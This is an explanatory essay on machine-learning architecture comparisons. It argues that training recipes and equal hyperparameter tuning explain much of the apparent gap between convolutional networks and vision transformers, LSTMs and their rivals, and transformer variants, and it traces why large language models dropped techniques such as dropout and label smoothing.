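A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. For example, suppose an image is two pixels high and three wide, and both rows are (0, 0, 9), so the right-hand column is bright. A 2 × 2 filter with −1 in its left column and 1 in its right column fits in two positions. It gives 0 in the left position and 18 in the right one, where the brightness jumps. If both rows are (0, 9, 9) instead, the edge is one pixel further left and the outputs are 18 and 0.

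Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, write this operation as an ordinary layer with a constrained weight matrix. For a filter with weights f₁ to f₄ and the same six-pixel image, the rows of the matrix are

(f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄, 0) and (0, f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄)

An unconstrained layer would have 12 free weights here, while the convolution has four. The zeros reflect the assumption that nearby pixels matter together, and the repeated weights reflect the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The difference is much larger for real images. A 3 × 3 filter for colour images has 27 weights whatever the size of the image, while a single unconstrained unit has 150,528 for a 224 × 224 image. If the assumptions are right, the network doesn't have to learn them from examples.

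### The vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) dropped most of these assumptions. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and treats each patch as a token. A 224 × 224 image becomes 196 tokens. Attention between all pairs of patches requires about 38,000 scores per operation, compared with 2.5 billion for all pairs of pixels. The network applies the same feed-forward weights to every patch, but its attention layers can connect any two patches from the first layer. It must also learn the image's layout, because the position signals initially carry no information about which patches are neighbours.

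When the researchers trained the transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularization, it was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. It overtook them when both were first trained on much larger collections, a step called pretraining. On random subsets of JFT-300M, Google's private set of about 300 million labelled images, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 (a residual network with 50 layers) with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. With the full set, transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate used earlier, that saving is equivalent to a lead of six months to a year.

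The ResNets in this comparison were close to the 2015 design. NFNets, the convolutional networks without normalization, appeared a few months after the vision transformer. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) lists an NFNet that reached 89.2% on ImageNet after 1,860 core-days of pretraining, where a core-day is a day of work by one core of a TPU, Google's AI chip. The largest vision transformer, pretrained on the same images, reached 88.55% after 2,300 core-days. So the vision transformer's compute advantage over ResNets did not extend to the best convolutional network of the time.

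### Old networks with new recipes

By 2020 training recipes had improved a great deal since the original ResNet. Researchers trained networks for longer, with more regularization, and on images that were randomly cropped, recoloured or blended. Papers often compared a new architecture trained this way with a ResNet trained the old way. The table separates the effect of the recipe from that of the architecture, using experiments that changed the recipe first. It gives accuracy on ImageNet without extra training images.

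| Experiment | Original | New recipe | New recipe and architecture | Recipe's share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues, ResNet-200 | 79.0% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 73% |
| Wightman and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | not changed | all |
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 78.8% | 82.0% | 46% |
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-200 | 78.2% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 54% |

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, added one technique at a time. The largest gains came from reducing weight decay and from label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain. But the techniques' effects depended on each other. Extending training from 90 to 350 passes through the data lowered accuracy by half a point, because the network overfitted until the researchers added more regularization. Dropout also lowered accuracy until they reduced weight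 decay. Researchers who tested longer training or dropout alone would have rejected it. The two architectural changes, both small and already in common use, together added 1.2 points.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept the ResNet-50 architecture unchanged and looked for the best way to train it. They reached 80.4% accuracy with 600 passes through ImageNet instead of the usual 90, so some of the improvement came from extra compute. A shorter version of the recipe used 100 passes and smaller training images, 160 pixels wide instead of 224, and still reached 78.1%. Because the work of a convolution grows with the number of pixels, this version took only a little over half the operations of the old recipe. At least two of the points gained therefore required no additional compute.

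Better training recipes also helped transformers and reduced their need for data. A mid-sized model from Dosovitskiy and colleagues scored about 78% when trained on ImageNet alone. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) recounts that another team quickly challenged the claim that transformers need huge image collections by introducing DeiT, a vision transformer with a training recipe designed for smaller datasets. A DeiT of the same size reached 81.8% on ImageNet alone.

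### ConvNeXt, step by step

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu, Mao and colleagues turned a ResNet-50 into a new convolutional network, ConvNeXt, by copying features of the Swin Transformer. Swin had already brought back some of convolution's assumptions by restricting attention to small windows and reducing the image's resolution in stages. Liu and colleagues first switched to a training recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, then kept it fixed while they changed the architecture.

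| Change (each added to the ones above) | Accuracy | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 4.1 |
| New training recipe | 78.8% | 4.1 |
| More of the layers in the third of four stages | 79.4% | 4.5 |
| Separate 4 × 4 patches at the input | 79.5% | 4.4 |
| Depthwise convolutions | 78.3% | 2.4 |
| Wider layers | 80.5% | 5.3 |
| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 80.6% | 4.6 |
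| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.9% | 4.1 |
| 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% | 4.2 |
| Fewer nonlinear functions | 81.3% | 4.2 |
| Fewer normalization layers, and layer instead of batch normalization | 81.5% | 4.5 |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| *Swin Transformer of similar size* | 81.3% | 4.5 |

The training recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.8 points gained, and the architecture for the other 3.1. The original ResNet-50 was 5.2 points behind Swin, so retraining it closed about half the gap.

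The individual architectural steps are harder to interpret. A depthwise convolution filters each feature separately and leaves other layers to mix the features. Switching to it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points but nearly halved the number of operations, which let Liu and colleagues widen the layers. The two changes only make sense as a pair, and together they raised accuracy by one point and the number of operations by about 20%. Some other steps, such as using patches at the input, changed accuracy by no more than the variation between repeated runs.

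None of the steps adds attention. The larger filter, the change closest to attention's long reach, added 0.7 points, and filters wider than 7 × 7 brought no further improvement. Liu and colleagues also tested their convolutional block in the layout of the original vision transformer, which has no stages. With local filters in place of attention, it classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as transformers with nearly the same number of operations. At three sizes, from 22 million to about 305 million weights, it scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, while the transformers scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%.

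Researchers had already tried each of these changes separately in convolutional networks. But Liu and colleagues knew which ones to combine because a successful transformer used them, so ConvNeXt is weak evidence that anyone would have found the combination without that transformer. NFNet is better evidence, since its designers were not converting a transformer into a convolutional network.

### Whose recipe?

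Comparing two architectures by training them with the same recipe can be unfair, because the recipe may suit one of them better. Wightman and colleagues demonstrated this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. They tuned a recipe for each, with the same batch size and number of passes over the training data, then trained both networks with both recipes.

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
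|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network beats the other when both are trained with its own recipe, so a controlled comparison that uses only one recipe could favor either network. A better comparison gives each network its best recipe, and the transformer then leads by half a point. That is more than chance would explain, because accuracy typically varied by only about 0.1 points when the researchers retrained a ResNet-50 with different random starting values. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, the transformer led by 1.3 points. A well-tuned transformer was therefore slightly better than a well-tuned ResNet-50, though the lead was much smaller than older comparisons implied.

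This objection also applies to the ConvNeXt result. Liu and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 with a recipe that other researchers had developed for transformers. Wightman and colleagues used a recipe tuned for ResNet-50 and averaged 79.7% with the same 300 passes, about a point higher. Measured from that baseline, the architectural changes would add only 2.3 points. ConvNeXt might also improve with a recipe of its own, so it remains uncertain how much of the gain comes from training and how much from architecture. Researchers comparing language models have dealt with the same problem by tuning each design separately.

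Bello and colleagues add that gains from the training recipe may not transfer to other datasets as well as gains from the architecture do. Many of the techniques they tested prevent overfitting, and developers often leave them out when they pretrain on hundreds of millions of images. The recipe's share of the gain on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of how much the recipe matters on very large datasets, where supporters of the vision transformer expected its advantage to be greatest.

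### Equal compute at large scale

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested that expectation with NFNets. They pretrained the networks on about 4 billion labelled images, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They kept the 2021 architecture and tuned little besides the learning rate and the length of training. Loss fell as a power law of compute over the whole range. The table compares their largest network with leading vision transformers on ImageNet, after each was trained further on that dataset.

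| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Presenting several altered copies of each image during the final training raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues took the transformers' accuracies from earlier papers, whose models had been trained on a slightly smaller version of the same dataset, and estimated how long each would take to train on the newer chips. The choice of chip matters because NFNets had been optimized for TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, the NFNet would need about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", apparently leaving out the thousands), more than the 210,000 for ViT-g/14. The two designs are therefore about equally efficient, and which one needs less computing time depends on the hardware.

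ImageNet may also be too easy to distinguish between networks that score about 90%. Many of its photographs contain several objects but have only one label counted as correct, so some of the remaining errors are not mistakes. Two networks with the same score could still differ on harder tasks.

Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, which they define as one that is expressive enough and passes gradients stably. This definition would exclude many networks, including the plain 34-layer network of 2015. Models usually meet it by using residual connections and normalization, or substitutes for them. The result supports the view that convolution and attention are interchangeable for image recognition, but it doesn't extend to the inventions that make deep networks trainable.

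### Networks with neither convolution nor attention

If convolution and attention are interchangeable, perhaps neither is needed. Tolstikhin and colleagues built MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches and arranges them in a table with one row per patch and one column per feature. One small feed-forward network processes each row, mixing the features within a patch. Another processes each column, mixing information between patches. Unlike attention, MLP-Mixer uses the same mixing weights for every image.

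After pretraining on JFT-300M, the largest Mixer scored 87.94% on ImageNet. This was 0.6 points below the largest vision transformer, but the Mixer took less than half as long to train. When trained only on ImageNet, a smaller Mixer scored 76.4% and a transformer of the same size class scored 79.7%. Both fitted the training images about equally well, so the Mixer's lower score was due to overfitting.

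Mixer still makes some assumptions about images, because it divides them into patches and processes every patch with the same weights. To compare its assumptions with those of a ResNet, the researchers scrambled every image the same way in training and testing. Rearranging the patches, and the pixels within each patch, had no effect on Mixer but greatly reduced the ResNet's accuracy. When they scrambled pixels across the whole image, Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%.

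Bachmann and colleagues removed the patches as well. Their plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes an image as one long list of numbers, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Trained on ImageNet alone, their best MLP scored 31.7% and an 18-layer ResNet scored 69.7%, but the MLP's input images were only 64 pixels wide. A larger MLP pretrained on 12 million other images scored 43.3%. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised this to 51.5%, which suggests that it recognized off-centre objects less reliably.

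Altering the training images partly compensated for the assumptions that MLPs lack. An MLP trained on images of the same object in many positions can learn that position doesn't matter, an assumption built into convolutions. Altering the images helped more than using a larger dataset. On CIFAR-10, an MLP pretrained on the 12 million images without alterations scored 69.9%, while one trained only on altered CIFAR-10 images reached 75.4%.

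The MLPs improved along a power law, but they needed a lot of data. Bachmann and colleagues estimate that the best use of ten times the compute is to make the model about 2.2 times larger and the dataset about 4.5 times larger, whereas for transformers the best split is even. They ran all their experiments on a single chip, so the results don't show whether a plain MLP could ever catch up. But the results suggest that the assumptions built into convolution mainly reduce the amount of data needed, and that this is valuable when labelled images are scarce.

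### Where transformers still lead

In more recent comparisons on narrower tasks, neither design leads consistently. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well networks trained only on ImageNet recognize objects from fragments of their outlines. Convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tested a convolutional network with 95 million weights and a transformer with 97 million in the same system for finding objects in aerial photographs. The convolutional version scored 11 points higher on one dataset, but the gap was smaller on a larger dataset. *SpiderNets* (2025), which used only a few hundred labelled images, found that pretrained transformers needed fewer examples to learn to predict people's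 fear of spider pictures. A transformer and a later version of ConvNeXt had the lowest projected errors.

Training also seems to matter more than architecture for how closely networks resemble human vision. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues, who found that the two designs predict activity in the human visual system about equally well when their training matches, and that the training task and choice of images matter more.

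Transformers may handle unusual images better than convolutional networks. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a transformer, with the same methods in 2021. The two networks resisted deliberately misleading images equally well, but DeiT-S was still better on distorted and atypical photographs, which Bai and colleagues attributed to attention. ConvNeXt's results cast doubt on that explanation, because it has no attention and its smallest version was still more accurate than the matching Swin Transformer on corrupted images and a set of unusually difficult photographs.

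The transformer has a clearer advantage in flexibility. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) describes NaViT, which packs patches from images of different shapes and sizes into one sequence and skips some patches during training. It matched the best ordinary vision transformer in the experiment with a quarter of the compute, mainly because it could process more images for the same amount of compute. Skipping patches is easy when a network treats an image as a list of tokens, but an ordinary convolution needs every pixel's neighbours. Smith and colleagues compared NFNets only with ordinary vision transformers, so their result doesn't account for this saving.

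Treating images as tokens also makes it easier to combine them with text. A transformer can process patches and words in one sequence, using the same layers and software for both, and each word can attend to the relevant part of the picture. Liu et al. and Smith et al. acknowledge this advantage, which is a good reason to standardize on transformers even if convolution recognizes images equally well. Convolution can still be used, because a convolutional network can process the image first and pass its output to a transformer as tokens. When Dosovitskiy et al. tried this for image classification, the combination did slightly better than a pure transformer with little compute and about equally well with a lot.

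## Language model designs compared under equal tuning

Image researchers closed much of the gap between convolutional networks and transformers by retraining the older networks with newer methods. A few years earlier, language researchers had found that uneven tuning also skewed comparisons between recurrent networks. When they searched for good settings for every design, many published differences shrank and some reversed.

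### How unequal tuning produces a winner

Before training a network, a researcher has to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the strength of regularization and the sizes of the layers. Someone who invents a design usually tries many combinations of these settings, then copies the older design's score from an earlier paper for comparison. The older design may have been tested with far fewer combinations.

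Suppose two designs are equally good. With randomly chosen settings, each reaches an average perplexity of 66, and the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The best of 5 attempts will average about 62.5, and the best of 100 about 58.5. A researcher who gives the new design 100 attempts and the old one 5 will therefore typically report an advantage of 4 points that doesn't exist. Only a longer search of the old design's settings will expose the mistake. Repeating the two winning runs with new random starting values will not, because the new design's winning run used better settings.

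In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) trained one-layer LSTMs with 24 million weights on WikiText-2. Perplexity was 76.3 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for WikiText-2 itself.

### Equal searches for recurrent networks

In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard LSTM cell with eight variants, each with one change, on classifying speech sounds, recognizing handwriting and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. For each of the nine cells on each task, they trained 200 networks with randomly chosen learning rates, sizes and other settings, for a total of 5,400 runs. They compared the best 20 of each 200.

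No version was significantly better than the standard cell. Fixing the keep gate at 1, so that the cell could never forget, made it significantly worse on all three tasks, as did removing the tanh that squashes the cell state before output. Removing the write gate or the read gate hurt speech and handwriting recognition but not music. Tying the keep and write gates together, as in the later ParaLSTM, made no significant difference.

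Among the settings, the learning rate alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation in results. A good rate was fairly easy to find, since rates up to a hundredfold apart could work about equally well. But a comparison at one badly chosen rate would have been of little use for judging the cells.

Melis and colleagues extended this approach to two rival designs that had beaten the LSTM in published results. The recurrent highway network puts its state through several processing steps for each token, and the NAS cell came from an automated search over thousands of candidates. The researchers gave the LSTM and both rivals 24 million weights each and used an automatic tuner to set the rest. The table shows the perplexities, and the researchers considered a gap of 1 point reliable.

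| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier result at similar size | Penn Treebank, tuned | WikiText-2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Its earlier result dates from 2014, and by 2016 other researchers had reached 69.0 with a slightly larger LSTM, mainly through better regularization. Melis and colleagues think the rivals improved less because their inventors had already tuned them well. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reports similar results, with a standard three-layer LSTM reaching 57.3 on the Penn Treebank.

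This comparison was still slightly unequal, because Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers but each rival at only one depth. On the Penn Treebank, the one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, almost the same as the one-layer NAS cell. On a third dataset, where regularization mattered less, the three designs nearly tied. It is safer to conclude that the designs were close and that the LSTM was at least as good as its supposed successors.

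Tuning this carefully takes many training runs. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for the four-layer LSTM, and trying just five values for each of six settings would have taken 15,625 (the paper's figure of nearly 8,000 mistakenly uses 6⁵ instead of 5⁶). Training a large language model that many times would be too expensive for anyone.

### A recurrent translator with the transformer's techniques

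The 2017 transformer beat Google's recurrent translation system GNMT by several BLEU points, but their designers had also trained them differently. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Chen, Firat and colleagues rebuilt the recurrent system as RNMT+, using newer techniques, several of them from the transformer. They gave it several parallel attention operations instead of one and normalized the values inside each LSTM cell. They also used label smoothing, raised the learning rate gradually at the start, and made all the chips update the weights together instead of separately.

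| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, published result | 24.67 | 38.95 |
| Larger transformer, retrained | 27.94 | 40.73 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 |

RNMT+'s lead is small, and the study measured variation only between checkpoints of the same run. But recurrence did not explain GNMT's deficit of 2 to 3 points, since RNMT+ is also recurrent and removed it. The techniques helped both designs. Using a single attention operation lowered the French score by 0.56 for RNMT+ and 0.90 for the transformer, while dropping label smoothing lowered it by 0.67 and 0.24, respectively. Neither trained stably without layer normalization.

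Recurrence still made training slower. RNMT+ needed about 10% fewer operations per sentence than the transformer, but it processed only 30 examples a second on each chip, compared with the transformer's 50. Both models took about five days to train on the French task, though Chen and colleagues used 32 chips for RNMT+ and 16 for the transformer.

The paper also tested hybrids. When a transformer processed the source sentence and a recurrent network produced the translation, the French score was 41.12. The reverse arrangement scored 39.92. So, at least for single sentences, the transformer was better at processing the source and the recurrent network was better at producing the translation. The experiment didn't test long documents, and RNMT+ still used attention to the source sentence, so the results don't show that a recurrent network could handle long documents or work without attention.

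### One recipe for dozens of modifications

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published modifications to the transformer in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million weights, and they trained each version on about 34 billion tokens before adapting it to other tasks.

Most modifications did not meaningfully help. The baseline's final loss was 1.838. Replacing attention with a simple convolution raised it to 1.989. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, did even worse, at 2.053, despite using almost four times as many operations. Most of the changes that did help were minor or required more weights or computation. Gated feed-forward layers lowered the loss to as little as 1.789 without adding weights or computation, and RMSNorm lowered it to 1.821. The Switch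 Transformer, which has many alternative feed-forward layers and uses only some for each token, reached 1.758 with five times the baseline's weights but about the same number of operations.

Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed, arguing that a useful change should work without special tuning. This did not tune every design equally, however, because the settings came from T5, a model almost identical to the baseline. Several of the successful modifications also came from the codebase used for the tests, so their inventors had probably developed them under similar conditions.

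Narang and colleagues tuned the Universal Transformer, the one modification they studied more closely, by trying 25 configurations. Only two did better than their first attempt. The better of the two lowered the loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the baseline's 2.182.

A Tencent team repeated the comparison with newer modifications. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 of them on a model with 1.2 billion weights, using the same recipe and 23 billion training tokens. They also trained the baseline with three different random seeds to measure how much results varied by chance. The standard deviation of its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 0.21 percentage points.

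Six modifications beat the baseline by more than twice that amount. But if 19 useless modifications were tested, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two remained. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, added 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which changes where normalization happens, added 0.7, but all three attempts to train it at 3 billion weights failed.

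The failures are harder to interpret. Attention Residuals lost 6.1 points and hyper-connections lost 2.0, although their inventors report benefits in much larger models. The test also left out part of the original hyper-connections design. These results mainly show that neither method works reliably as a drop-in change at this size.

### Rankings that change with size

The best design at one size may not be the best at another, even with equal tuning. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten designs at several sizes. The table gives the loss for five of the designs, along with the slope of a straight line fitted to performance against compute. A higher slope means that performance improves faster as compute increases.

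| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| MLP-Mixer | not tested | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not tested | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 0.23 |

The Evolved Transformer, an automatically discovered mixture of convolution and attention, was slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer at the smallest size and behind at every other. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 0.9 points higher at the small size and 3.5 lower at the base size. Performer, which replaces standard attention with an approximation that takes less compute, improved about as much as the transformer from the tiny to the small size but less with each later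 increase. From base to large, its loss fell by 0.07 and the transformer's by 0.14. The ordinary transformer had the highest scaling slope of all ten designs, though others had a lower loss at some sizes.

The slopes are only a rough guide. The Switch Transformer has the lowest slope in the table partly because it started from a low loss and partly because Tay and colleagues, as they acknowledge, configured its largest version badly. They also used one training recipe at every size, so a design that needed different settings as it grew would appear to scale poorly. Gundlach and colleagues avoided that problem by tuning the learning rate for each family across sizes, and still found that the LSTM fell further behind as compute increased.

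Ranking designs by loss can also be misleading. The largest MLP-Mixer and the second-largest transformer had the same loss, 1.61, but on SuperGLUE the Mixer scored 58.9 and the transformer 78.3. Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they replaced attention's softmax with a function that scores each token independently. Loss rose by only 2.4%, but benchmark accuracy fell by 16 points.

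### Controlled comparisons on a trillion tokens

A fair comparison may also find no difference because the experiment is too small to detect one. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that random variation alone could change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in a typical academic experiment, where a model with 1.3 billion weights is trained on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu therefore trained small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. In one task, the model reads a shuffled list of links between items and must name the item several links away from a given one, without writing down the intermediate steps.

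These experiments exposed an inequality that tuning alone cannot remove. Recurrent designs such as Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet include a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, while the standard transformer has none. Allen-Zhu gave every design a version of this component, called a Canon layer:

h′_t = h_t + w₀·h_t + w₁·h_(t−1) + w₂·h_(t−2) + w₃·h_(t−3)

Here h_t is the list of values for token t, and the w's are learned weights, one for each entry in the list. With Canon layers everywhere, the recurrent models stored about 40% more facts in their weights, but the transformers could follow chains of links two to four times as long. The recurrent states had ample room for the whole text, so Allen-Zhu attributes their models' shorter chains to small errors in storing and retrieving information, which accumulate with each link. If each lookup succeeds 95% of the time, eight in a row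 succeed only 66% of the time.

Allen-Zhu tested these findings on ordinary text in a later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026). Each of the 64 runs trained a model with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens, and each configuration was tested with two or three well-chosen learning rates. No run was repeated with a different seed because an 8-billion-weight run cost about $100,000.

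In transformers of every size, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. At 8 billion weights, the modified model needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.4. The modified model also used a different position signal, so the gain may not come entirely from the Canon layers.

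Canon layers also changed the ranking of recurrent designs. Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention, a simpler design that adds new entries to its memory without correcting old ones, but the two tied when both had Canon layers. Much of the benefit of Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate memory may therefore have come from mixing nearby tokens, which a much simpler component can do.

Gated linear attention with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the transformers at every size, but the transformers kept one clear advantage. When Allen-Zhu asked for a birth year stated somewhere in 500 tokens of text, every recurrent model did worse than the transformers of the same size, even though the recurrent models had received two to three times as many weight updates from the same number of tokens.

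The transformer's advantage in following chains is less certain in practice. On a simple question that required combining two stated facts, almost every model scored near the 33% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50%, but most of that lead disappeared when the facts were surrounded by 500 tokens of other text.

### Which differences remain

Performance differences between designs in the same family have mostly been small. A well-tuned LSTM matched the designs proposed to replace it, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual improvements to the transformer reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Gated feed-forward layers and local mixing do seem to help, but they add little compute, and a developer without them could compensate by training with somewhat more.

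The difference between attention and a fixed-size memory is more robust, although it depends on the task. Even after careful tuning, the two differ when a model has to find a particular fact in its input, including when the text is short. The difference is hardly visible in single-sentence translation or average benchmark scores, so researchers who relied on those measures could reasonably have considered the two interchangeable.

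## Techniques that large language models dropped

Developers of large language models have kept attention, residual connections and normalization but have dropped other techniques that researchers once considered just as important. A technique can disappear because something else has the same effect, or because the shortage that made it useful has ended. In the second case, the technique should help again when the shortage returns. Regularization has begun to help again as researchers prepare for a shortage of new text.

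### Training one layer at a time

Early deep networks were very sensitive to their random starting weights, as *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) recalls, and some starting points led to much worse results than others. The first widely used remedy came from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2006. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) describes the general procedure, which has three stages:

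1. Train the first layer alone, without labels. In one version, the layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and a temporary second layer tries to reconstruct the image from that list.
2. Train the next layer the same way on the first layer's output, and continue to the top.
3. Add labels and train the whole network together, starting from the weights learned so far.

The pretraining of today's language models is different, because it trains all the layers at once.

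*Representation Learning* (2012) attributes the benefit of the 2006 method to two effects. The optimization effect is that gradient descent starts from weights it can improve. The regularization effect is that the early layers have already learned general features of images, so the network is less likely to memorize its training labels.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether deep networks just needed more training time. They trained plain networks with two to nine hidden layers on 60,000 images of digits, using ordinary gradient descent on all the layers at once. Their best network had 12 million weights and misclassified 35 of 10,000 test digits. The previous record was 39, set by a convolutional network with layer-by-layer pretraining. A difference of four images could easily be chance, so the two networks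 are best treated as equally accurate.

It did so with more compute and more varied data. Training took almost five days on a graphics card, compared with around six months on an ordinary processor. Before each pass through the data, the program rotated, stretched and warped every digit at random, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. This prevented overfitting, but it relied on people knowing that a slightly crooked 4 is still a 4. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms, though they expected the best methods to combine both.

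Better starting weights and activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside each layer) also contributed to the decline of layer-by-layer pretraining. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) says that carefully scaled starting weights, better optimizers and convolutional designs made pretraining unnecessary for top results, but that pretraining still gave some advantage. Researchers adopted these improvements and the ReLU activation function at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

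The networks in the digit experiment used an old activation function, a version of tanh, so a new one was not necessary for this task. Their starting weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, a range that happened to suit them well. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, these weights and this version of tanh multiply a small signal's variance by about 1.09, so the signal stays about the same size from layer to layer. With weights half as large, the factor would be 0.27, and only about 0.003% of the variance would remain after eight layers. A good starting scale was therefore probably necessary, though nobody had to derive it from theory.

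### Regularization for repeated data

Researchers usually train image networks on each example many times. A large network can eventually memorize the answers, and its error on new images then rises even as its training error falls. Researchers developed several ways to prevent this.

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's values to zero at each training step and enlarges the others so that each value's average over many steps stays the same. At a rate of 0.5, the values (1, 3, 3, 9) might become (2, 0, 0, 18) at one step and (0, 6, 6, 0) at the next. A network that recognizes one particular image by an unusual combination of units will fail on that image whenever one of them is set to zero, so training favours features that are useful on their own.

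Label smoothing changes the probabilities that a network is trained to give each label. With 1,000 categories and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 90.01% for the correct label and 0.01% for each of the others. Without smoothing, a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. In early stopping, a simpler technique, the researcher regularly measures the error on images kept out of training and keeps the version of the network from just before that error began to rise.

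Early stopping, dropout and label smoothing lose their purpose when a model sees each token only once. The model predicts each batch of text before training on it, so its training loss already measures how well it handles new text. The two don't diverge, so early stopping has no turning point to detect, and dropout only adds noise and disables part of the model. Label smoothing can raise a language model's loss by distorting the probabilities it learns. If the next token is certain, a model that has learned to give it only a 90% probability incurs an extra loss of about 0.105. Most text also allows several continuations, so the data already discourages overconfidence.

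*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) described training without label smoothing. For people with limited data, it suggested a dropout rate that starts at zero in the first pass through the data and rises in later passes. Developers gradually reduced dropout. The usual rate was 0.5 in 2012, the larger 2017 transformer used 0.3, and GPT-2 used 0.1. The paper on Meta's LLaMA does not mention dropout.

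Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether language models do better without dropout. They trained BERT, which fills in hidden words, on 10 billion tokens, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. They compared no dropout with rates of 0.1 for BERT and 0.3 for Pythia. The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and very slightly better on a test of logical inference. In another experiment with the larger Pythia model, averaged over three random seeds, a rate of 0.15 was less harmful than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

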